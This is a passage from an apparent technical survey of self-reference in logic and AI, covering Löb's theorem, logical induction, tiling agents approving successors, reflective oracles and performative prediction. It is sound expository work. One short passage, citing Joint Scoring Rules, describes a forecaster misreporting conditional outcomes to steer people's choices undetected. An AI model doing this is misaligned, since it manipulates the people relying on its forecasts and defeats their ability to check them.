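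This is a serious limit, because the inside sentence is true. A natural plan for improving the system is to give its own reflection principle a small probability at first and raise it later by conditioning. The plan fails because the principle has probability 0, which conditioning cannot raise. The system can still be certain that it is coherent. We can add that certainty as a requirement in the fixed-point proof because every candidate there is coherent, whereas only the fixed point is sure to satisfy the reflection principle.

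### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore wanted a theory without this problem about infinity. She also wanted to keep self-referential sentences, because speakers can produce them by accident. In her example, a candidate called Smith says he doesn't have high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says that day, without knowing that he will be Prime Minister himself.

Her theory applies Kripke's construction to a set of possible worlds. In each world, an agent would assign a probability to every world. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent gives probability 1/2 to the blue world and 1/2 to the red one. At the first stage, "the ball is blue" gets its truth value in each world. At the second stage, "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2" becomes true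 in the blue and red worlds. At the third stage, "I am certain that this probability is 1/2" becomes true in those two worlds.

Some sentences have no truth value in some worlds, so their probability is a range. Suppose the agent gives three worlds a probability of 1/3 each, and A is true in the first, false in the second and without a truth value in the third. The probability of A then ranges from 1/3, counting only the first world, to 2/3, counting the third as well. "The probability of A is at least 0.3" is therefore true, and the same sentence with 0.7 is false. With 0.5 it has no truth value, because 0.5 falls inside the range.

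In Campbell-Moore's theory, the liar sentence has the widest possible probability range, from 0 to 1. G has the same range if the agent is certain of what its own probabilities are, whereas Christiano and his co-authors give G a probability of exactly 1/2.

Her theory does allow exact introspection, as long as a truth predicate appears in the right place. The principle reads

True("Pr("A") ≥ r") → Pr("Pr("A") ≥ r") = 1

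and there is a matching principle for the claim that Pr("A") is not at least r. For the ball, these principles make the agent certain of the exact number. For G, neither "the probability of G is at least 1/2" nor its negation is true in Kripke's sense, so the principles require nothing. The philosopher Michael Caie had presented the clash between exact introspection and the laws of probability as a reason to doubt that rational beliefs must obey those laws. Campbell-Moore answers that the usual statement of introspection is at fault. Her version follows a proposal by Johannes Stern, who held that passing between a sentence and its name is a job for the truth predicate and not for predicates such as "necessary" or "probable".

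Campbell-Moore's theory also satisfies a form of the Gaifman condition for ranges, provided that the probabilities over worlds add up properly for infinite collections of worlds. But it weakens the laws of probability. "L or not L" has no truth value in Kripke's construction, so its probability can be as low as 0, and the contradiction "L and not L" can have a probability as high as 1. The choice between the two theories depends on which failure does less harm. In Campbell-Moore's theory, the usual laws can fail only for sentences that Kripke's construction leaves without a truth value, and ordinary reasoning about balls and doors stays exact. In the other theory, G has a usable probability, but the system is wrong about the numbers.

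Neither theory includes a method for building the system. Campbell-Moore provides axioms, but they capture her theory completely only when combined with a rule that takes infinitely many premises, and no program can apply such a rule.

### Prices that a program can compute

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, forever. A separate program slowly proves theorems, and the algorithm has to estimate which sentences will turn out true before the proofs arrive. For example, a sensible reasoner that hasn't yet calculated the billionth digit of π gives a probability of about 10% that it is a 7, even though arithmetic already determines the answer.

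Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 80 cents. The traders in this market are all the programs that can calculate their trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A system counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is far weaker than coherence, which requires the system to account for every logical connection at once.

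To set the day's prices, the algorithm first combines the traders into a single one that would exploit the market if any of them could, then looks for prices at which this trader cannot gain. Such prices can be found by considering an adjustment that raises the price of every share the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The algorithm prices only finitely many sentences each day, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some prices are left unchanged by this adjustment, and the problem with Restall's infinite family does not arise. At those prices, the trader either leaves a share alone, buys it for the full $1 or sells it for $0, and none of these can earn a profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices by brute-force search and allows a gain of at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to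 no more than a dollar over all time.

Brouwer's theorem again requires continuity, and here the traders have to supply it. Write Prₙ for the prices on day n, and take a liar-like sentence for each day:

χₙ ↔ Prₙ("χₙ") < 0.8

A share in χₙ pays out if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A trader would profit by buying at every price below 80 cents and selling at every price from 80 cents up, but the rules forbid this strategy because it switches abruptly from buying to selling. A permitted trader might buy one share below 79.9 cents, sell one above 80.1 cents, and change its order smoothly in between, so that it trades nothing at 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows. It gets so close that no fast trader can tell whether it is slightly above or slightly below 80 cents, and to any efficient test it appears 80% likely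 to be below.

They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow" is to be true. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability for it should fall, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability should rise. As 10 o'clock approaches, your probability settles so near 80% that you can't predict the scanner's reading.

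χₙ differs from G in an important way. No theorem settles whether Pr("G") is below 1/2, but the price on day n is the output of a calculation that anyone can repeat. Once the theorem prover has repeated it, the system learns whether χₙ was true, and its price for χₙ moves to 0 or 1. Like the step logic of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, a logical inductor can eventually have exact knowledge of its past beliefs and is inexact only about its present ones.

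### Beliefs about present and future prices

The guarantee about present beliefs resembles the reflection principle, with two tolerances added. It applies to sequences of sentences that a program can quickly write down, such as "the nth digit of π is a 7" for each n. If the price of the nth sentence on day n lies between a and b, and is not too near either end, the system gives a price close to $1 to the sentence "today's price of the nth sentence is between a and b". If the price lies clearly outside that interval, the system gives the same sentence a price close to $0. Both the margin that counts as "too near" and the remaining error shrink to zero as n grows. For digits of π, the system learns to price each digit sentence at about 10 cents and to be almost certain that this price is between 5 and 15 cents.

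There is no such guarantee for a single sentence on a particular day, because the system may not yet have learned how the sentence relates to the probabilities it assigns. The reflection principle covers every sentence and requires complete certainty, which no program can achieve.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two main results about future beliefs. First, the probability the system gives a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects to give it later, so it does not keep a probability low while expecting to raise it tomorrow. The second result is a form of self-trust. On the assumption that it will later give A a probability above 95%, the system gives A a probability of roughly 95% or more today, even if it now thinks A unlikely without that assumption.

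The system should not completely trust its later probabilities for liar-like sentences. Let A be equivalent to "on a certain later day, my probability for A will be below 1/2". If the system assumes that its later probability will be exactly 1/2, then A is false, and it should give A a probability near 0 today. If it assumes only that the later probability will be very close to 1/2, it should give A a probability of roughly 1/2. The theorem on self-trust allows both answers because its conditions take effect gradually instead of starting at an exact threshold. The system can therefore trust its future self about doors and digits and still predict when its future self will be wrong about a paradox.

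Nearly all these guarantees concern the long run. Prices become fully coherent only in the limit, and the errors in the results about present and future beliefs shrink with no useful bound on how fast. The definition of a logical inductor permits nonsensical prices for the first million days, since a finite stretch of bad prices cannot give a trader unlimited profits. A designer who inspects the system on a given day therefore cannot conclude from the theorems that its beliefs about itself are accurate yet.

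The system stays uncertain about some general questions even in the limit. For any length that a program can compute from n, the system learns by day n to be almost certain that no proof up to that length derives a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic. But its probability that the axioms are consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the theorems it receives don't rule out non-standard numbers, one of which might code an infinitely long "proof" of a contradiction.

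Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time and has no way to choose which questions to work on.

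## What a system can assert about its own reliability

A logical inductor never becomes certain that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, however many theorems it receives. An assistant that answers questions only by deriving sentences from its axioms has a related limit. Suppose a user asks whether to trust its proofs and hopes to hear "if I prove something, it is true". If the axioms are true, every instance of this claim is true, but the assistant can prove the instance for a given sentence only if it can prove the sentence itself.

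### Provability as a formula of arithmetic

With knowledge and belief, a designer has to choose rules for the predicate. With provability, the rules follow from what a proof is. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. It can therefore have a code number, as a sentence can, and a program can check whether a given number codes a proof of a given sentence. A provability predicate is an arithmetical formula that makes use of this:

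Prov("A"): some number codes a proof of A from the system's axioms

Suppose that a program can list the axioms and that they include Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of adding and multiplying natural numbers. Then the following hold for all sentences A and B:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it proves Prov("A").
- Closure: the system proves Prov("A → B") → (Prov("A") → Prov("B")).
- Introspection: the system proves Prov("A") → Prov("Prov("A")").

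Factivity for this predicate would be Prov("A") → A, and the set of all its instances is the soundness schema. Montague's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove every instance. One unprovable instance is the case where A is "0 = 1". It amounts to ¬Prov("0 = 1"), which states that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove it.

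A system can confirm that it has proved something by checking the proof. "No number codes a proof of 0 = 1" is harder to confirm because it is about all numbers. *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* (Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, 2026) locates the boundary between these two kinds of claim for any list of true sentences that a program can generate. Such a list can include every true claim that some number has a given checkable property, because a search will eventually find the number, but it cannot include every true claim that all numbers have such a property. For example, it omits the sentence equivalent to "I am not on this list", which is a true claim about all numbers.

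### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb determined which instances of the soundness schema a system can prove. His theorem states that if the system proves Prov("A") → A, it also proves A. For the proof, assume that the system proves Prov("A") → A, and let the diagonal lemma supply a sentence C. The system can then prove each of these lines:

1. C ↔ (Prov("C") → A), by the diagonal lemma.
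2. Prov("C") → Prov("Prov("C") → A"), from line 1 by necessitation and closure.
3. Prov("C") → (Prov("Prov("C")") → Prov("A")), from line 2 by closure.
4. Prov("C") → Prov("Prov("C")"), by introspection.
5. Prov("C") → Prov("A"), from lines 3 and 4.
6. Prov("C") → A, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. C, from lines 1 and 6.
8. Prov("C"), from line 7 by necessitation.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

C is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Curry's argument proves any sentence, because the truth schema applies to all of them, but Löb's argument proves A only if the system proves "if A is provable, then A". A system that proved this for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including "0 = 1". Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which A is "0 = 1".

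A designer can add the missing instances as new axioms. The larger system then proves that the old system's proofs are sound, but its own proofs may use the new axioms, and Löb's theorem applies to it too. Repeating this produces a series of systems in which each proves the soundness of those below it, much like Tarski's levels.

The proof uses only the three listed properties and the sentence C, so it also works for belief or knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that standard modal logics of knowledge and belief, including S5, become inconsistent once they contain reflective sentences such as C.

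Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the effect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), following work by Andrew Critch, gives a bounded version of the theorem and applies it to a game between two copies of a program. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the other will cooperate. Each can show that if such a proof exists, both cooperate. For large enough k, the bounded theorem turns this conditional into a proof that both cooperate, so each copy finds the proof it is looking for.

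### Machines that know their own code

A system can write down Prov only if it has an exact description of itself. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, asks what happens when a system may lack such a description. He considers an idealised machine that knows logic and Peano arithmetic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows all of this. Everything it knows is true. He writes "the machine knows that" as an operator K, which attaches to formulas of arithmetic.

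Each program can be assigned a number, called its code. A machine knows its own code if it knows, of some particular number, that the program with that code lists exactly what the machine knows. The logician William Reinhardt showed that a truthful machine cannot know both its own code and that it is truthful.

The operator K has no diagonal lemma of its own, which is why modal logic was safe. But a machine that knows its code is m can replace "I know A" with "program m lists A". This is a statement of arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma applies to it, giving a sentence N with

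N ↔ program m does not list "N"

Since the machine also knows that it is truthful, it can derive N as in Montague's proof and run into the same contradiction.

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could consistently know that it is truthful and that it has some code. The difference lies in the order of two symbols:

∃e K(my code is e): there is a number that the machine knows to be its code.

K ∃e(my code is e): the machine knows that some number is its code.

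Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, using difficult theorems about infinite ordinal numbers. A machine of this second kind can still form a sentence like N for each number m, but it can derive only "if my code is m, then N". It never derives N without that condition, because it cannot determine which m is its code.

Alexander proved that the machine can instead know its exact code if it does not have to know that it is truthful. His construction goes as follows:

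1. For each number n, write a set of axioms that includes logic, arithmetic, closure, introspection and "what I know is exactly what program n lists". Leave out factivity. For each axiom A, add "I know A", "I know that I know A" and so on.
2. Given n, a program can compute the code of another program, which lists everything that follows from these axioms.
3. By a theorem of Kleene's, there is an n for which program n and the computed program list the same things.
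4. Choose this n and let the machine know exactly what follows from its axioms. What the axioms state about program n is then true, and so are the other axioms.

Everything this machine knows is true, but it does not know this and cannot learn it, because Löb's proof applies once the machine knows a program that lists everything it knows. The machine can know "if I know A, then A" only if it knows A. An assistant that can inspect its own source code is closer to Alexander's machine than to Carlson's, so it should expect to have no general proof of its own truthfulness.

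Several machines can share the two kinds of knowledge. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) ranks a family of theories. Each theory can state the exact code of every theory in the family and the truth of those ranked below it. Alternatively, each can also state its own truth, but then it can state the exact codes only of lower-ranked theories. If the theories also contain some basic facts about computable ordinals, both results require every descending path through the ranking to end. Without those facts, some rankings with endless descents are possible, but Alexander's proof does not construct one.

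### What Willard's systems give up

Following an idea of Kleene's, a designer can make any system assert its own consistency by adding the axiom "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this sentence". But if the other axioms include Peano arithmetic, Gödel's second theorem implies that the enlarged system is inconsistent. The assertion alone therefore doesn't tell a user whether the system is consistent.

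Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and really is consistent. He built such systems by removing assumptions about large numbers. Peano arithmetic proves that addition and multiplication are total, meaning that they give a value for every input. Willard's systems start instead from operations such as subtraction, division and logarithm, whose results never exceed the largest input. They can express 3 + 4 = 7 as 7 − 4 = 3, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Roughly speaking, Gödel's and Löb's arguments fail for these systems because the arguments pass from one proof to longer ones with much larger code numbers, and the systems cannot prove that those numbers exist.

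The systems differ in how much they give up. The successor of a number is the next number, and a cut-free proof uses no intermediate lemmas.

| Operations the system proves total | Consistency it can prove |
|---|---|
| Not successor, addition or multiplication | No ordinary proof ends in 0 = 1 |
| Successor and addition, but not multiplication | No cut-free proof ends in 0 = 1 |
| Successor, addition and multiplication | Neither of these |

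Robert Solovay, extending work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that proving successor total already rules out the stronger statement about ordinary proofs. Willard later established the last row for natural systems of that kind (*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, 2011). A system in the middle row cannot infer that ordinary proofs are safe too, because it cannot prove that every ordinary proof has a cut-free counterpart. Such a counterpart always exists, but it can be enormously longer than the ordinary proof.

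Willard's systems prove every theorem of Peano arithmetic that attributes a checkable property to all numbers, provided it is rewritten in terms of subtraction and division. They also prove an approximation to the soundness schema: "If I prove A, then A holds for all numbers that are not unusually large." In one version, a number is not unusually large if some number exceeds it by at least two. For sentences stating only that a number with a checkable property exists, this gives the unrestricted schema, "if I prove A, then A." Willard showed that the unrestricted schema for claims about all numbers is inconsistent even in these systems.

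Willard conceded that the systems are awkward. He meant them to partly explain how people can bring themselves to reason without being able to prove that their reasoning is consistent. Losing the totality of multiplication is a serious drawback for an assistant that has to do ordinary mathematics. The designer also adds the consistency claim as an axiom, so a user's reason to believe it is Willard's proof about the system rather than anything the system derives.

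### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) describe a practical form of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent acts only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor with the same axioms, goal and rule for acting. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of highly similar agents, because the design then repeats like tiles.

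The agent can prove that its successor will take no action b without first proving "b achieves the goal". To approve the successor, the agent has to infer from such a proof that b does achieve the goal. This inference is an instance of the soundness schema for the agent's own axioms. If the agent could foresee b, it might avoid the schema by proving directly that b works. But a more capable successor is meant to find actions the agent has not thought of, so the agent needs the inference for all of them in advance. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms whose soundness it can prove, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last.

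Weaver (2013) shows in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the obstacle also affects simpler tasks. Suppose a machine may open a valve only after proving a statement A, such as "the pressure is safe". An assistant with the same axioms reports that it has proved A. The machine then knows only that A is provable, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows how the check will come out. The machine may also have a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A is too long to write down. A designer can handle both cases by letting the machine open the valve if it proves either A or Prov("A"), the statement that A is provable.

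This amendment does not cover every case. The system might prove "A, or I can prove A" without being able to prove either part. Or the condition might be that every number has some property, and the system might prove "for each number, I can prove that it has the property" without being able to prove the condition. Consistency is an example, since it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If a number does not code such a proof, the system can verify this by calculation. If a number does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. So the system can prove that each instance is provable, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove the general statement.

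### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's solution adds a predicate Asr for "assertible", meaning that there is a perfect justification for asserting the sentence. The axioms include

A → Asr("A")

for every sentence A, but not the reverse. Others state, for example, that if every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the claim, and that whatever follows from assertible sentences is assertible. A last axiom states that the system's other axioms are assertible. The system can then work through an arbitrary proof line by line and conclude

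∀x (Prov(x) → Asr(x))

In words, everything the system proves is assertible. Here Prov covers proofs in the enlarged system, including those that use the axioms for Asr, so the claim is about the system itself, not the weaker system it extends.

If the machine may open the valve whenever A is assertible, it gets the right result in all the cases above. When the assistant has proved A, the machine can conclude that A is assertible. It can conclude the same from "A, or I can prove A", because each part implies that A is assertible. If it can prove that each instance of a general claim is provable, then each instance is assertible, and so is the claim. Weaver also proved that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible.

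This approach limits the logic the system can use. Let U be equivalent to ¬Asr("U"). If U held, it would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts U, so the system proves ¬U. Adding "if A is assertible, then A" would therefore produce a contradiction. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, since otherwise the system could prove that "0 = 1" is assertible. He uses intuitionistic logic, in which refuting "not A" does not establish A.

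Even then, the system cannot deny that "0 = 1" is assertible. Since it proves ¬U, it also proves that ¬U is assertible. If U were assertible too, "0 = 1" would follow from assertible sentences and would be assertible itself. So if "0 = 1" were not assertible, U would not be either. But U states that U is not assertible, so denying that "0 = 1" is assertible would commit the system to U, which it has refuted. The machine can therefore rely on Asr to open the valve, but it cannot assure a user that nothing false is assertible. That assurance comes from Weaver's proof, which the machine cannot carry out without proving its own consistency. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) adds a truth predicate that obeys the truth schema. It also adds a predicate for meaningfulness, because the system can no longer treat every grammatical sentence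 as meaningful.

### Trust without proof

An agent that acts on probabilities does not have to prove that its successor is sound. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. In that paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

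One of their agents compares whole policies, each giving a response to every possible observation, and picks the one with the highest expected value. If a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour, then any policy in which the agent rewrites itself is no better than one that behaves the same way without the rewriting. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and has no separate later self to trust.

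When the agent chooses each response separately, the results require a further assumption, that its choices do not get stuck in a combination worse than another it could have reached. The paper calls this "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and then looks for weaker assumptions. It describes all its results as sketches. This approach avoids Löb's theorem, but its conclusions depend on assumptions about the agent's decisions, and the agent may approve a successor that it expects to make occasional mistakes.

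Other recent work also requires less than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that a self-improving system trust its successor approximately and for a limited time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) restricts the system to a finite set of proposed changes and a bounded evaluation of each, which leaves open how it performs outside those bounds.

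## Predicting an output when the prediction can change it

Alexander's machine knows its own code exactly but cannot know that it is truthful. A user might only want an assistant with access to its own code to predict its next output. A complete self-description often contains this prediction, because the code determines the output, or at least its probability. But when the output depends on the prediction, a correct prediction can be impossible.

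### A program that contains its own code

It may seem that no program can contain its complete code, because the copy would need to contain another copy, and so on without end. Yet this line of Python prints exactly its own text:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores a template with a gap, marked %r. (The doubled %% stands for a single %.) The second half fills the gap with a quotation of the template and prints the result. The template holds enough to rebuild the whole line without containing itself. Programmers call such programs quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The diagonal lemma uses the same trick, filling a formula's gap with the formula's own quotation name.

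Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalises the trick from printing to any other use of the code. Let Q be a program that takes a piece of code and a further input y. The theorem states that some program e, when given y, does whatever Q would do with e's own code and y. If Q counts the characters in the code, for example, e outputs its own length. We can construct e as follows:

1. For any program x, let d(x) be the program "run x with the code of x as its first input". A machine can write d(x) by editing text.
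2. Let B be the program that takes a piece of code x and an input y, writes out d(x), and runs Q on d(x) and y.
3. Let e be d(B). Given y, e runs B on B's own code and y. B then writes out d(B), which is e, and runs Q on e and y.

A program that has its own code can run it. If a user asks the assistant what it would answer to "Is the door open?", it can run a copy of itself on that question and report the result. This takes at least as long as answering the question, but the prediction is correct if the copy starts in the same state. The method fails when the assistant has to predict its answer to the question it is answering. The copy then gets the same question and starts a copy of its own, and so on, so none of them finishes.

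### Questions with no correct answer

Better prediction would not always help. Suppose we ask the assistant "Will you answer no to this question?" and accept only "yes" or "no". If it answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so its answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", so it is wrong again. If it stays silent, the correct answer is "no", but only a bystander can give it.

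The bystander loses this advantage if the system can consult the prediction first. Let P be any program that takes the code of another program and predicts whether it will output "yes" or "no". By Kleene's theorem, there is a program D that runs P on D's own code and outputs the opposite. If P makes a prediction about D, the prediction is wrong. If P runs forever, D never outputs anything, and P has made no prediction. Letting P also predict "no output" doesn't help, because we can write D to output "yes" in that case. So every such P fails to predict at least one program that consults its prediction and does the opposite.

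D doesn't need to be intelligent, and an engineer could build it from a few switches. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a scenario in which such a device meets the intelligence imagined by the mathematician Laplace. That intelligence knows the position and momentum of every particle, so it can calculate the whole future of a deterministic universe. In the scenario, it must reveal its prediction to the device. The intelligence can know how the device would respond to each possible announcement, but none of these announcements would be true.

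The argument also limits how fast a prediction can be made. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied it to "deciders", programs that answer yes-or-no questions. He showed that no general method can predict, within time T, every decision that deciders make within T. If P always finished well within T, D would also finish within T, and P would predict its answer wrongly. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes Lloyd's conclusion that a decider cannot in general know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole decision process. He took this to explain why most people think they have free will.

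Lloyd's result rules out a shortcut that works for all deciders, but a particular decider may still have one. For example, an assistant that answers "yes" to everything can predict its next answer immediately.

### Announcing a probability

P has to choose between "yes" and "no". A prediction can also be a probability, and a system that randomises can make a probability correct. Suppose the assistant reads an announced probability p that it will answer "no", and then answers "no" with probability

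0.9 − 0.6p

Suppose that when we announce a probability p for an output, the system produces that output with probability 0.9 − 0.6p, so a higher announced probability makes the output less likely. If we announce 0, the real probability is 0.9, and if we announce 1, it is 0.3, so both predictions are wrong. The announcement is correct if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625, the fixed point of the formula.

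We could also have found it by repeated correction. Announcing 0.5 makes the real probability 0.6. Announcing 0.6 then makes it 0.54, and the next two corrections give 0.576 and 0.5544. Each correction overshoots, but the error is 0.6 times the previous one, so the announcements approach 0.5625.

Now suppose the assistant answers "no" exactly when p is below 1/2. Any announcement below 1/2 makes the real probability of "no" equal to 1, and any other announcement makes it 0, so no announcement is correct.

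A correct announcement always exists if the real probability depends continuously on the announced probability p. On a graph of the real probability against p, an announcement is correct where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The curve cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a continuous curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to predictions with more than two outcomes. The threshold assistant has no correct announcement because its curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it at p = 1/2 without touching it.

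If raising the announced probability never lowers the real one, the graph can jump only upwards. It cannot jump from above the diagonal to below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A prediction that tends to make itself true therefore always has a correct announcement, even if the system reacts abruptly.

A designer can smooth out the threshold by adding noise. Suppose the assistant misreads p by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction. Its probability of answering "no" then falls steadily from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, and announcing p = 0.5 is correct. But the announcement has to be very precise. If we announce 0.501, the real probability is 0.45, and if we keep replacing the announced probability with the real one, the announcements soon alternate between 0 and 1.

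### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, keep the sharp threshold and put the randomness into the prediction. They consider machines that can flip coins and consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers queries. A query names a machine M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. For machines that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle obeys these rules:

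- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Suppose M asks the oracle whether M's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 and M would always output 0. If it were less, the oracle would answer 0 and M would always output 1. So the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers 1 half the time. If M asks about 0.8 instead, it outputs 1 with probability 0.8 by the same reasoning, so the oracle answers 1 20% of the time.

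As with the probabilistic reflection principle, M can learn its own probability to any accuracy but not exactly, because the oracle answers at random only when that probability equals the threshold.

Fallenstein and colleagues still have to show that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all machines at once. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Write down a guess for every query, giving the probability that the oracle answers 1, and a guess for every machine, giving the probability that it outputs 1.
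2. Correct the guess for each query. It becomes 1 if the guess for the machine is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
3. Correct the guess for each machine by following it for one step. If it flips a coin, average the guesses for the two states that could come next. If it consults the oracle, use the guess for that query to weight the average. If it halts, use its output.
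4. These corrections meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which also supplied the reflective assignment of probabilities. Some list of guesses is therefore one of its own allowed corrections.

The guesses for queries in that list define a reflective oracle.

The oracle also lets two agents reason about each other. In the game Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic players who could predict each other perfectly would be in D's position, because whichever was due to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, each player asks the oracle which choice has the higher expected payoff, and the oracle answers at random if the payoffs are equal. Both then play heads half the time. In general, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination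 of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Many games have several equilibria, and for each one, some reflective oracle produces it.

The players therefore agree on an equilibrium only because they share an oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says this assumption is hard to justify for real agents. It also reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values. But the program doesn't indicate when a guess has settled, so an assistant could not tell whether to rely on the current one.

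### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Outside logic, predictions that change their own outcomes usually do so through the people who act on them. Machine learning researchers call such predictions performative. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new loans, the new model changes the bank's lending, which changes the data again. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this process as a loop in which optimising the model alternates with a shift in the data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition to mixtures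 of several models.

Economists faced this problem decades ago. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct public forecasts can exist. Their proofs did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

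Perdomo gives a method that does not need a continuous response. A learning algorithm makes forecasts for n rounds, observes the outcomes that follow, and keeps every forecasting rule it used. For each new case, the final predictor picks one of these rules at random. Its forecasts agree with the outcomes on average, as measured by a chosen set of tests, with an error that can shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

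This is consistent with the example of the threshold assistant, for which no announcement is correct. A predictor could announce a number just below 1/2 half the time and a number just above it otherwise. The assistant would answer "no" after every low announcement and never after a high one, so "no" would come up half the time, matching the average announcement. Separating the low announcements from the high ones would show that all of them were badly wrong. But the tests in Perdomo's worked examples vary continuously with the forecast, so they cannot separate two numbers that are close enough together.

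Perdomo also proves that forecasts can agree with outcomes perfectly and still be useless. Suppose the assistant answers yes with whatever probability we announce. If we announce 1/2, we are right, but its answers are as unpredictable as coin flips. We would also have been right if we had announced 0 or 1, and we would have known every answer in advance.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, avoid the search for a fixed point by making the forecast conditional on the decision it influences. In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. A forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and many people fall ill. But the forecast "few cases with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the policy makers do, because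 the forecast affects cases only through their decision. The threshold assistant can also describe itself with a conditional statement: "If you announce a probability below 1/2, I will answer no, and otherwise I will answer yes."

According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a forecaster who makes conditional forecasts can influence which action people choose by misreporting what would follow from one of the options. If people avoid that option because of the forecast, nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual ways of scoring forecasts do not generally reward correct ones, even when the forecasts are conditional, and they propose replacements.

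### Choosing among several correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction. If the system announces the probability p, the real probability of a run is

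p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three announcements are correct. The table also includes the false announcement that a run is certain. The last column gives the expected squared error, which is the average of (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't.

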